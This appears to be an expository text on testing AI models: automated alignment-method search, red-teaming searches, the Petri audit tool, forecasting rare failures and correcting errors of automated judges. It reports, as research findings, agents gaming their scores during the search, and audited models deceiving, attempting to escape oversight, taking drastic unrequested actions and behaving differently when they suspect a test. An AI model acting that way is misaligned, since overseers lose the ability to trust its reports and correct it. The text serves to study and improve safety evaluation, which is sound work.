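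Methods that scored better on the known benchmarks did not always score better in the audit. For deception, the untrained model had a Petri score of 7.5 on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. A method from the middle of the leaderboard scored 5.4 and the winning method scored 5.7, a difference within the margin of error. For prompt injection, the score fell from 8.7 to 2.5 with the middle method and only slightly further, to 2.1, with the winner. The team audited just four methods for each failure, so it is uncertain where the benefit levels off.

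Using several benchmarks seems to have been important. When agents worked on prompt injection with only one benchmark, their best method closed 70.9% of the gap on it but only 2.0% on a second, and did worse than the untrained model on a third. The method did transfer to the withheld benchmark, where it closed 69.4% of the gap. In a larger test on jailbreaks, three teams each worked with a different single benchmark, and none of the winning methods improved results on the other benchmarks by more than 0.03 on average.

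The check on general ability excluded a collapse, but it was weak enough to allow losses that users might well notice. It rejected a method only if the drop on a test of knowledge, mathematics or instruction-following was statistically significant, which at these sample sizes required a drop of roughly 11 to 13 points. All ten winning methods lowered the instruction-following score, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points.

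Chen, Wen and Kirchner also collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours for each. The ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after searching for an average of 6.4 hours. The team does not consider this a direct comparison, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 noisy scores, which biases it upwards. A figure that Anthropic published alongside the report makes the contrast look even larger, because it compares the agents' best methods for deception, which closed 85% of the gap on average, with all six human proposals, which averaged 20%.

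Starting the agents from human ideas did not help. Thirty runs that each began with one of the 30 ideas did about as well as 30 runs without one. Giving five agents five different ideas made the search for jailbreak defenses more varied at first, but the agents had converged again after about 20 methods. Different starting points had helped a lot in April, but the August agents all began with the same literature survey, which may have made outside suggestions less useful.

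A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. Others copied the format of a benchmark in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan. None of these attempts became a winning method. The monitor was another Claude model, as were the auditor and judge in Petri, so any blind spot these models share could affect the search, the monitoring and the audit.

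In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 made more than 50 attempts in 60 hours. Training on its best data set, which had about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Unlike in the main study, Sonnet 5 was trying to improve the Petri score itself, so the score was not an independent test of the result.

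## Searching for prompts that make a model fail

An evaluator who looks for failures runs the same loop as a developer who looks for a good configuration, except that a high score means the model behaved badly. The developer will use only one configuration, but the evaluator wants to find as many different failures as the budget allows, because each may need its own fix. This kind of testing is called red teaming, after military exercises in which a "red team" plays the enemy.

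### Bayesian red teaming

In early automated red teaming, researchers had a language model write a huge number of test prompts and then ran them all. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization*, used a surrogate model to choose which prompts to run. They mainly tested BlenderBot-3B, a chatbot with 3 billion parameters, looking for prompts that made it give offensive replies.

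The program chooses prompts from a fixed list called the input pool. The largest pool held a million prompts written by a language model, and others came from public collections of dialogue. A pretrained network turns each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that tends to be similar for sentences with similar meanings. A Gaussian process uses the embeddings to measure how close two prompts are and to predict the judge's score for untried prompts. Scores run from −1 to 1, and a score above zero counts as a hit.

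To keep the program from collecting near copies, Lee and colleagues subtract a penalty for similar wording. The program looks for the prompt $u$ with the highest value of

$$f(u)-\lambda\,g(u;T^+),$$

where $f(u)$ is the judge's score for the reply, $T^+$ is the set of hits so far, and $g$ measures how much wording the hits would share if $u$ joined them. For $g$ they use Self-BLEU, which compares each text in a set with the others and averages the overlap in single words and word pairs. Only $f$ needs a surrogate, since the program can calculate $g$ from the text before running anything.

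Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.5. Prompt A has a predicted score of 0.40 and an overlap of 0.60, so its value is $0.40 - 0.5 \times 0.60 = 0.10$. Prompt B has a predicted score of 0.35 and an overlap of 0.45, so its value is 0.125 and it ranks higher. The real search applies expected improvement to this difference and adjusts $\lambda$ according to how similar the hits have become.

Lee and colleagues gave each method 20,000 queries to the chatbot. These are the results for the pool of a million prompts:

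| Method | Hits | Share of prompts tried | Self-BLEU of the hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice from the pool | about 160 | 0.8% | 51.6 |
| Surrogate choosing from the pool | about 2,060 | 10.3% | 50.8 |
| Surrogate choosing prompts and changing a few words | about 7,820 | 39.1% | 48.6 |

The hits from the surrogate searches overlapped with each other slightly less than those from the random search, so the gain did not come from repeating the same wording. But some of the hits in the table will be the judge's mistakes, and Lee and colleagues did not group the hits into distinct failures, so there could be far fewer separate faults than the 7,820 hits.

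A much simpler method sometimes did better than the basic surrogate. Offensive prompts tend to get offensive replies, so the team also ran the classifier on the prompts themselves and tried the most offensive ones first. On a second pool of machine-written prompts, this method had a hit rate of 41.5%, against 11.4% for the surrogate. Giving the surrogate the same ratings raised its hit rate to 52.5%. The ratings, which take little compute, helped more here than learning from earlier trials, but using both worked best.

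Failures on inoffensive prompts matter more for ordinary users. Lee and colleagues removed every prompt that the classifier rated offensive from the pool of a million. Random choice then produced hits 0.6% of the time, while the surrogate with ratings produced them 6.4% of the time. The version that also changed words reached 15.6%.

Newer searches for failing prompts often use a language model to write the candidates, so they don't need a fixed pool. Gaussian processes are still used for other kinds of input. *Where World Models Break* (2026) tested world models, which predict how an environment will change, by searching a library of 12,016 inputs with 64 queries per run. Random search reached the chosen failure score in 10.9% of runs, a Gaussian process in 40.6%, and the paper's own method in 54.7%. The method's lead over the Gaussian process at that threshold could have been chance.

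### Why diversity has to be part of the objective

After the first hit, a surrogate predicts high scores for similar prompts, so a program that maximizes the number of hits will use many of its tests on variants of the same failure. Suppose one search gets 400 hits in 1,000 tests, all from the same fault, and another gets 40 hits from ten faults. The second search gives the developer ten faults to fix instead of one, despite having a tenth of the hit rate. Removing duplicates from the first search afterwards would correct the count, but 399 tests would still have been wasted.

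An objective without a diversity term can make this hard to see. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (Maji and Ghose Chowdhury, 2026) compared ways to divide a budget among 70 airline customer-service tasks, using 824 recorded trials of an agent built on GPT-4o. Each task had an impact score from 1 for a simple lookup to 5 for an action that cannot be undone. The best method at small budgets, a form of Thompson sampling, keeps a probability distribution for each task's failure rate. It draws a random value from each distribution, multiplies it by the task's impact score and runs the task with the highest product. This gives more trials to tasks the agent has often failed and to high-impact tasks that have had few trials.

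With 50 trials, the adaptive method collected 215 of a possible 250 impact points (86%), while running the tasks in turn collected 62 (25%). But repeated failures of the same task all count, so a method could reach 250 with 50 failures of impact 5 from only a few tasks. Running the tasks in turn covered 50 different ones, which an evaluator who wants a list of separate faults might prefer. The adaptive method suits someone who wants to know how reliably the most dangerous tasks fail. Its advantage also shrinks as the budget grows. At 700 trials, it collected 99.7% of the possible points, compared with 81.2% for running the tasks in turn.

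*DreamTest* (2026), which tests agents trained by reinforcement learning, counts failures in two ways. One count excludes exact repeats of known failures. The other includes only distinct failure behaviours, so small changes to a test that reproduce the same behaviour do not add to the total. Self-BLEU compares only wording, so it can rate a set of prompts as diverse when they all expose the same fault, or as repetitive when they expose different ones.

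### Keeping the best prompt in each category

Another way to preserve diversity is to keep a separate incumbent for each kind of prompt. MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune introduced in 2015, is the standard method of this type. The evaluator first divides the prompts into categories, and the program then repeats three steps:

1. Pick a category that already has a prompt and write a variant of that prompt.
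2. Run the variant, score the reply and decide which category the variant belongs to.
3. Keep the variant if its category is empty or if it beats the prompt there. Otherwise discard it.

An evaluator testing an assistant that answers questions about meeting transcripts might sort the questions by what they ask and by where in the transcript the answer lies. The table uses invented numbers to show the highest failure score so far in each category, on a scale from 0 to 1.

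| Question asks | Answer in the first half | Answer in the second half |
|---|---|---|
| Who said something | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| When something happens | 0.3 | empty |
| How many people agreed | 0.5 | 0.6 |

A new counting question about the second half scores 0.7 and replaces the one that scored 0.6, even though the best score in the table is 0.9. A question about timing in the second half enters with a score of only 0.2 because its category is empty, and later variants can improve on it. A search that kept only the best question so far would have discarded both and continued rewording that one. GEPA similarly protects instructions by revising those that do best on at least one question.

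The method finds variety only across the categories the evaluator has chosen. The table has no row for sarcasm, so if that is the assistant's real weakness, sarcastic questions have to compete with others in the same category. Adding categories would help, but it would leave fewer tests for each. With 200 tests and 100 categories, each category gets two on average.

### An adaptive search with an equal-budget baseline

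In *Evaluation-as-Search*, Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues (2026) ran a search of this kind on real meeting assistants, but let the list of categories grow during the search. Their categories are reasoning demands, such as remembering who said something or putting events in order. One language model, the planner, uses the results so far to choose which demands to test next. A second writes questions that a participant might plausibly ask, and the program drops any that are too similar to earlier ones. A judge then rates each answer from 1 to 5 for faithfulness to the transcript and for completeness, and a rating of 3 or below on either counts as a failure. The judge is given only the transcript, the question and the answer, not what the planner was looking for.

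To keep the planner from settling on a few productive demands, the program gives each demand $d$ the score

$$\hat\mu_d+\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{k_d}},$$

where $\hat\mu_d$ is the share of questions on that demand that exposed a failure (near misses count half), $k_d$ is the number of those questions and $N$ is the number of questions overall. After 100 questions, a demand with two failures in 20 scores $0.10+0.48=0.58$. One with no failures in five scores $0+0.96=0.96$, so it looks more worth testing, since five questions say little.

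Khairy and colleagues compared versions of the search on five transcripts, with three runs per transcript and 200 questions per run:

| Version | Share of questions that exposed a failure |
|---|---|
| Full search, in batches of ten | 7.1% |
| One question at a time | 6.5% |
| Without the scores for each demand | 6.2% |
| All 200 questions written at once | 4.5% |
| Demands chosen at random | 2.9% |

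The full search found about 14 failures per run, compared with six when the program chose demands at random. The two versions did about equally well in the first batch, and the full search pulled ahead later, as expected if the planner learns from the results. Removing the scores for each demand made no statistically significant difference, so they may not have contributed anything. Asking one question at a time also made no significant difference.

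Part of the planner's 14-to-six advantage over random choice may come from its ability to predict which questions are hard before seeing any results, rather than from feedback. Writing all 200 questions at once uses no feedback, yet it found about nine failures. Even the random version is a fairly strong baseline, since a language model still wrote and checked each question.

### Automated audits over many turns

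Some failures appear only after a long exchange or when a model can use tools, so the search has to try whole conversations to find them. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), the tool used to check the alignment methods in the August study, automates this with two models in addition to the target, which is the model under test.

A researcher writes a seed instruction that describes a scenario, the tools the target model should have and the behaviour to look for. An auditor model plays the user and generates the results of the target's tool calls, so a "file" that the target opens may be text the auditor has just written. After each reply, the auditor can continue the conversation or roll it back to an earlier point and try something else. Rolling back turns the audit into a tree search, with each attempt a new branch. A judge model then scores the transcript on 36 dimensions, such as deceiving the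 user. The researcher reads the transcripts with the most worrying scores and revises the seed instruction.

Anthropic tested 14 models with 111 seed instructions and five auditors, for a total of 555 conversations per target. The audits found several kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and attempts to escape oversight. Early auditors often responded to a refusal by repeating much the same request, which rarely worked, so Anthropic changed their instructions to encourage rolling the conversation back sooner. People still have to supply most of the ideas because models, though good at writing variants of an existing scenario, were poor at inventing realistic ones from nothing. The audits may therefore miss failures unlike those the seed instructions describe.

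A failure found by searching can be followed up with a controlled experiment. In one audit, Anthropic placed models in fictional companies with documents that revealed apparent wrongdoing, and some models tried to report the company to outsiders. After reading the transcripts, the researchers identified four factors that might affect this behavior and varied each separately. Models reported less often when company leaders seemed uninvolved. But some still tried to report a company for dumping clean water into the ocean, although the documents described this as harmless.

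Targets sometimes tell that a scenario is artificial, and may then behave better than they would in real use. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added a classifier that checks what the auditor is about to send and returns it for rewriting if it seems implausible. The classifier and more realistic seed instructions together produced a median 47% drop in the rate at which Claude models said they were being tested. Several models also took drastic actions that nobody had requested less often. The likely reason, which Anthropic found in the transcripts, is that the new scenarios hid the opportunity for bad behaviour among ordinary material, and some targets never noticed it. A lower score may therefore mean only that the target did not notice the opportunity.

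Later work tests models in more realistic settings. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a setting on top of Petri that simulates a coding agent working inside an AI company. Anthropic has since released a third version of Petri, with an add-on that can use the same system prompt and surrounding software as the deployed model. It has also handed the project to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) starts from public records of real coding sessions and has the auditor continue them for several turns. An auditor could hardly invent such a detailed history, and the extra turns can reveal behaviour that a single added request would not.

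### From failures found to failure rates

None of these searches measures how often a model fails in ordinary use, because they choose prompts that are likely to make it fail. In the experiments by Khairy and colleagues, GPT-5.2-chat failed on 5.2% of the questions that the search wrote for it. The same model failed on 32.4% of a set of 1,047 questions, each of which had already exposed a failure in one of three assistants, including GPT-5.2-chat. Neither figure measures how often people in real meetings get a bad answer.

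Petri's scores also depend on the mix of seed instructions. Suppose 20 of 181 seed instructions give the target a reason to deceive, and it deceives in half of those 20. The deception rate is 10 in 181, or 5.5%. Adding 20 similar instructions would raise the rate to about 10% without any change in the target. Anthropic therefore recommends using the scores to compare models rather than treating them as absolute values.

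Rollbacks add to the problem because they let an auditor retry from the same point in a conversation. If a target misbehaves in 5% of attempts from that point, an auditor who tries ten times has a 40% chance of seeing the misbehavior at least once. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) disabled rollbacks to simplify measurement, so each audit had a single branch of at most 30 auditor turns.

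Estimating the base rate of failures requires a random sample of the prompts in question. If $N$ random prompts produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on that rate is about $3/N$. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the 3 is $-\ln 0.05$, rounded. With 3,000 random prompts and no failures, the upper bound is 0.1%, which would still allow up to 10,000 failures in ten million similar queries.

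The calculation assumes the judge catches every failure. If it catches only 80%, the bound rises to 0.125%, or 12,500 failures in ten million queries. The calculation also assumes the evaluator drew the prompts at random from the kind that users will send. An adaptive search that finds nothing in 3,000 attempts provides no such bound, because it may have tried only prompts from a part of the set with few or no failures.

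An evaluator can test risky prompts more heavily and still estimate a rate if the sampling rule is known. Suppose 1% of users' prompts are about drug doses. The evaluator tests 500 random prompts from this group and finds 20 failures, then tests 500 from all the others and finds none. The raw failure rate is 2%, but weighting each group by its share of real use gives

$$0.01\times4\%+0.99\times0\%=0.04\%.$$

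Although no failures were found among the other prompts, their failure rate could still be as high as 0.6% by the rule of three, enough to produce far more failures than the drug questions do. Weighting also cannot correct the results of a search that always runs the highest-ranked prompt, as the basic form of Bayesian red teaming does after its random start, because most of the pool then has no chance of being selected.

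### Forecasting the worst prompts at deployment

Random testing becomes impractical for very rare failures, since ruling out a rate of one in ten million takes about 30 million tests without a failure. Jones and colleagues get more information from each prompt by measuring its elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled reply shows the behaviour. A thousand prompts, each run once, may all get safe replies even though their elicitation probabilities range from one in a million to one in a thousand. The spread of these values gives some indication of what a larger set of prompts would contain.

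Let $Q_p(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in $n$ reaches or exceeds. It serves as a forecast of the highest probability among $n$ prompts. The method first converts each probability $p$ to a score,

$$\psi=-\ln(-\ln p),$$

which increases with $p$ and stretches out the differences between very small probabilities. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples, shows that maxima from many distributions approach one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape, for which the logarithm of the share of prompts above a high score falls along a straight line:

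$$\ln P(\text{score}>\psi)\approx a\psi+b,\qquad a<0.$$

They fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test set. Setting the share equal to $1/n$ and solving for the score gives

$$Q_\psi(n)=-\frac{\ln n+b}{a},\qquad Q_p(n)=e^{-e^{-Q_\psi(n)}}.$$

The paper prints $\ln n-b$ in the first of these formulas, but $\ln n+b$ is what follows from the fitted line.

In practice, the straight line means that $-\ln p$ shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.01% and one in 1,000 has at least 0.1%. The values of $-\ln p$ are 9.21 and 6.91, so the factor is 0.75. Continuing the line gives these forecasts:

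| Number of prompts | $-\ln p$ | Highest expected elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 3.89 | 2.1% |

A deployment can be risky even if no single prompt is. When each of $n$ prompts runs once, the chance of at least one failure is

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

If 10,000 prompts each have an elicitation probability of 0.01%, running each one once gives a 63% chance of at least one failure. Jones and colleagues forecast this total risk as well as the highest elicitation probability of any single prompt.

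For the main experiments, they generated 100,000 prompts on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, up to 900 times as many. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% when they used 900 prompts to predict the result for 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores instead of just the highest ones.

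The predictions were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, although the error fell as the test set grew. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but leaves out every other wording. A smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled replies and checked them for a key word. Its predictions were off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of 1.5, and three times out of four they were right about whether the highest probability would exceed 50%.

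Real deployments can involve billions of queries, far more than these tests covered. Jones and colleagues argue that reaching that scale requires only a little more extrapolation along the same line. They had no data from deployments that large to check this claim, and ten points from a small test set may not show where the trend stops being linear.

The method also assumes that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, and the experiments did not examine what happens when they don't. In the example above, the highest elicitation probability forecast among 100,000 prompts is about 2%. Suppose one in 1,000 deployment prompts is of a kind missing from the test set and has an elicitation probability of 50%. About 100 of the 100,000 prompts would be of this kind, and about 50 of them would produce failures. A larger test set drawn from the original distribution would not have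 revealed them. The distribution could shift because users find new applications or because attackers adapt to the model's defences. Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecast with real queries after release.

They also see a role for adaptive search, though it has its own errors. It can find a failure too rare for any user to encounter, or miss a common one by testing the wrong kind of prompt.

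## Errors of the automated judge

Evaluators search for failures because failures are rare, and that rarity also makes a judge's flags hard to trust. The share of flags that are correct depends on the base rate $q$, the judge's sensitivity $s$ and its false positive rate $f$. Sensitivity is the share of real failures that the judge flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless outputs that it flags by mistake. Of all outputs, a share $sq$ are real failures with a flag and a share $f(1-q)$ are harmless outputs with a flag. The positive predictive value is therefore

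$$\text{PPV}=\frac{sq}{sq+f(1-q)}.$$

Suppose 100 of 100,000 prompts make a model fail, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.02. It flags 90 of the failures and 1,998 of the 99,900 harmless outputs, so only 4.3% of its 2,088 flags are correct, even though it classifies 98% of all outputs correctly. On a test set with equal numbers of failures and harmless outputs, about 98% of its flags would be correct. A good result on such a test set therefore doesn't guarantee that most flags will be correct in a search where failures are rare.

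| Base rate | PPV with a 2% false positive rate | PPV with a 0.2% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 83% | 98% |
| 1% | 31% | 82% |
| 0.1% | 4.3% | 31% |

At a base rate of 0.1%, a judge that caught every failure would raise the PPV only from 4.3% to 4.8%. Cutting the false positive rate to a tenth of its value would instead raise the PPV to 31%. A search that steers towards failing prompts also raises the PPV, because it increases the base rate among the outputs it tests, unless it is steering towards outputs that the judge wrongly flags as failures.

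### Adding a second judge

An evaluator could send every flagged output to a second judge and keep only those it also flags. If the second judge has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first judge's, it flags 81 of the 90 real failures and about 40 of the 1,998 harmless outputs. The PPV rises to 67%, but the evaluator misses nine more failures.

Independence means that the second judge is no more likely to flag a harmless output that the first judge flagged than any other harmless output. Two language models with similar training may well break this assumption. For example, both might flag a reply that uses alarming words but contains nothing dangerous. If the second judge flags half of the first judge's false positives, 999 of them remain and the PPV is only 7.5%. Even if it flags a tenth of them, the PPV is 29%, less than half of what independent errors would give.

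### Judging many outputs per prompt

Evaluators often draw many replies to the same prompt and count the prompt as a failure if the judge flags any of them. If the judge's errors are independent, the formula for random search applies again, and the probability of at least one false flag among $K$ harmless replies is $1-(1-f)^K$, where $f$ is the false positive rate. When $f$ is 2%, this probability is 18% for ten replies and 87% for 100. Keeping the probability to 5% for 100 replies would require an $f$ of about 0.05%.

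If a model never fails, every success a search method records on it is an error by the judge. A method that draws one reply per prompt would still have a measured success rate of about 2% on such a model, and one that draws 100 replies per prompt would have a measured success rate of 87%.

The judge may mislabel most replies to a few prompts and hardly any to the rest. It then falsely flags fewer prompts than if its errors were spread evenly, but it will keep making the same error on new replies to the affected prompts.

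### Judges checked against people

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares automated judges with human labels on the kind of output produced by searches for failures. The team sent 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test collection, to four open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, both as plain requests and using four automated attack methods. One of these methods, Best-of-N, makes up to 10,000 attempts per request and keeps the reply most likely to count as harmful.

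A judge called StrongREJECT first screened all the replies. Hired labellers then rated 6,642 of the replies it had flagged, on a scale from 1 for a clear refusal to 5 for full compliance, with 3 or more counting as harmful. They rated willingness to comply, so instructions that would not work in practice could still count as harmful. The team rechecked 90 of the labellers' assignments and agreed with 95% of the harmful-or-harmless decisions.

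The flagged replies included 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless ones, according to the published counts, which gives a PPV of 22%. The paper reverses the two percentages, but the counts fit its statement that low ratings were more common than high ones. The replies chosen for labelling came from a deliberate spread of models and attacks, so the PPV could be quite different in another evaluation.

The team then tested four other judges (Aegis-Guard, HarmBench's own classifier, JailJudge and LlamaGuard-3) on 2,746 of these replies, half of them harmful. Their average accuracy was 53% or 57% (the paper gives both figures), only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy varied with the attack, the subject of the request and the model that wrote the reply. For example, HarmBench's classifier correctly judged 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's replies to plain requests and 58% of Gemma-27B's.

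Changing the score threshold at which a judge flags a reply would not have helped much. AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold, is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful reply gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance. On Llama-3.1-8B's replies, JailJudge's AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 across the attacks.

These low figures apply only to replies that StrongREJECT had already flagged as harmful, rightly or wrongly. If 9,500 of 10,000 replies are obvious refusals that every judge clears, a judge can be about 98% accurate overall while being right on only 55% of the other 500, which are the ones an evaluator needs help with. The design cannot measure how many harmful replies StrongREJECT missed, because nobody labelled the replies it had cleared.

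The labels also give some evidence that the judges share errors. On several requests, the four judges agreed almost unanimously but usually disagreed with the people. Three of the judges were 51% to 59% accurate overall, but only 17% to 30% accurate on replies that all the other judges had got wrong. Part of this drop could arise because the judges all flag too many replies, which would make most of their errors fall on harmless ones. The agreement on particular requests is harder to explain this way, and it suggests that a panel of judges can agree strongly and still be wrong.

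To estimate how much judge errors had inflated the results, the team multiplied each attack's success rate by the fraction of the judge's flags on that attack's outputs that were correct (the PPV). In one comparison, this moved Best-of-N from the highest success rate to the lowest. Such a drop is plausible because Best-of-N makes thousands of attempts and needs only one flag to count as a success. The correction is rough, however, because it does not add back successful attacks that the judge missed, and it treats each success as depending on a single flag.

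The team advises collecting several flagged outputs for each request instead of stopping at the first. If each flag has a 22% chance of being correct and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one is correct rises to 71% for five flags and 92% for ten. But if the judge consistently misclassifies the replies to one request, all ten flags may be false, so a person still has to read some of them.

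Requiring several flags before counting a success protects against false alarms only if the number of outputs is fixed. In the example with a 2% false positive rate, 100 harmless outputs have an 87% chance of producing at least one flag but only a 5% chance of producing five or more. Ten thousand harmless outputs would produce about 200 flags. The stricter rule also misses real failures that occur in only one reply in 100.

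As another remedy, the team selected the 41 requests on which judges had been most accurate, which raised average accuracy to 70%. That figure is probably somewhat too high, because the team used the same labels to select the requests and to measure accuracy. A test of only easy-to-judge requests may also leave out subtle harms.

### When success rates can be compared

Evaluators cannot rely on a biased judge to inflate every result equally, which would do less damage to comparisons than uneven bias. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. They set out two conditions that together justify comparing success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare (conceptual coherence), and each rate must measure its quantity accurately (measurement validity).

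A published comparison of two attack methods lacks conceptual coherence because its success rates measure different things. One method succeeded on 89% of requests and the other on 31%, but the first had 392 replies per request to choose from and the second had one. Even if each reply had only a 1% chance of success, 392 independent replies would include at least one success 98% of the time. The comparison therefore cannot establish which method is better per attempt, even with a perfect judge.

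Chouldechova and colleagues also used Llama 2 7B to repeat a baseline from a study of 17 attack methods. The original study drew one reply to each unmodified request and reported a success rate of 31%. Chouldechova and colleagues drew 50 replies to each, and at least one counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best attack in the original study reached 88% with about 50 attempts, so much of its apparent advantage over the baseline could have come from the extra attempts. The remaining gap of five points is hard to interpret because the two teams used different judges.

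Measurement validity can fail even when each method gets one reply. If a system truly fails on a share $\alpha$ of requests, its expected measured rate is

$$s\alpha+f(1-\alpha).$$

In one example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each fail on 50% of requests and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but the measured failure rates are 46% and 60%. These figures imply that the judge has a sensitivity of 0.76 and a false positive rate of 0.16 on the first system, and 0.90 and 0.30 on the second. Because overall accuracy does not reveal this difference, they recommend reporting both error rates separately for each system and attack method.

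Changing the judge can reverse which of two models appears safer. Chouldechova and colleagues cite results by Andriushchenko and colleagues for the same attack on Claude Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A rule-based judge put the attack's success rate at 24% for Haiku and 40% for Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge put it at 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet. These results don't show which judge was more accurate, so it is unclear which model was safer against that attack.

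The requests can also undermine validity. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten requests that the study of 17 attacks had classed as violations of OpenAI's rules on political activities. They judged that complying would clearly break the rules in only one case. Seven requests were borderline, often because they asked whether the model could do something rather than telling it to, and two were clearly allowed. Even a judge that correctly detects compliance with such requests does not measure harm.

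### Working back from the flag rate

If the judge's error rates are known, an evaluator can estimate the base rate without knowing which flags are correct. Rogan and Gladen published the method in 1978 for disease screening. The share of outputs that the judge flags is $p=sq+f(1-q)$, and solving for the base rate gives

$$\hat q=\frac{p-f}{s-f}.$$

In the opening example, the judge flags 2,088 of 100,000 outputs, or 2.088%. Subtracting the false positive rate of 2% leaves 0.088%, and dividing by $0.90-0.02$ recovers the true base rate of 0.1%. Without the correction, the estimate would be about 21 times the true rate. With these error rates, the raw flag rate overstates base rates below about 17% and understates those above.

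When failures are rare, a small error in the false positive rate can change the corrected estimate greatly. If the false positive rate is 2.1%, the same flag rate gives an estimate of −0.014%, which is impossible. If it is 1.9%, the estimate is 0.21%, about twice the original figure. An error in the sensitivity matters much less. Changing it from 0.90 to 0.80 moves the estimate only from 0.10% to 0.11%.

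Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, explain that an estimate below 0 or above 1 means the observed flag rate and the assumed error rates are inconsistent. The error rates may be wrong or may come from a different population. Chance can also produce a negative estimate. In the opening example, even with both error rates known exactly, random variation in the number of flags gives a 95% interval from about 0% to 0.2%.

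Evaluators usually have to estimate the judge's error rates from labelled examples, which adds more uncertainty. Edwards and colleagues give an example from a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. In a separate validation study, the test detected 94.1% of infections and gave one false positive among 32 uninfected people. The corrected estimate is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the survey is compatible with no infections.

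The same problem occurs with language-model judges. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) examines whether the items that models recommend exist in a catalogue. For a film catalogue, it had only three labelled examples for estimating how often the judge wrongly accepted a missing item, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses the correction to count similar pairs among scientific review comments, and sets the result to zero whenever the flag rate is below the judge's false positive rate of 3.2%. Zero is a possible value, unlike a negative one, but it can hide that the flag rate is inconsistent with the assumed error rates.

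*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng et al., 2025) gives a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in both of the judge's error rates. In one example, a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones, and marks 30% of all answers as correct. About 200 human labels bring the 95% interval below 10 percentage points, provided the judge has graded a very large number of answers.

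An interval of 10 percentage points is too wide to be useful when the base rate is 0.1%. Estimating the 2% false positive rate to within 0.05 percentage points would require labels for about 300,000 harmless outputs, three times the number of outputs the search tested.

Lee and colleagues also work out when it is better to use the human labels to estimate the rate directly, without a judge. If a judge is equally accurate on both kinds of output, their formula shows that using it helps only when its accuracy is above about 85% for a true rate of 50%, or about 99.9% for a true rate of 0.1%. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer, and none was good enough for the correction to improve on human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, another set of comparisons.

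### Correcting a large judged sample with a small labelled one

Prediction-powered inference corrects the judge's flag rate without estimating the two error rates. People and the judge both label a random sample of the outputs, and the evaluator subtracts the human flag rate from the judge's. Subtracting this difference from the judge's flag rate on the large sample gives the corrected estimate.

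Suppose a judge flags 30% of 10,000 replies. In a random sample of 500 further replies, the judge flags 31% and people find failures in 24%. The judge's rate in the sample is seven points too high, and subtracting this from 30% gives a corrected estimate of 23%.

Adding judge-labeled replies to a human-labeled sample helps more when the judge agrees with people more often. If half of all replies are harmful, 500 human labels alone estimate that share with a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. Adding a very large sample labeled by a judge that is right on 95% of both harmful and harmless replies reduces the standard error to 1.0 point, which would otherwise take 2,500 human labels.

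With a poor judge, plain prediction-powered inference can be worse than using the labels alone. A later version called PPI++ therefore adjusts how much weight the judge gets:

$$\hat q=\bar y+\lambda(\hat p_{\text{large}}-\hat p_{\text{labelled}}).$$

Here $\bar y$ is the failure rate that people found, and the two $\hat p$ terms are the judge's flag rates on the large and labelled samples. Setting $\lambda=1$ gives the original method, and $\lambda=0$ uses only the human labels. PPI++ uses the $\lambda$ that makes the estimate most precise. With $\lambda=0.5$ in the example, the estimate would be $24-0.5\times1=23.5\%$.

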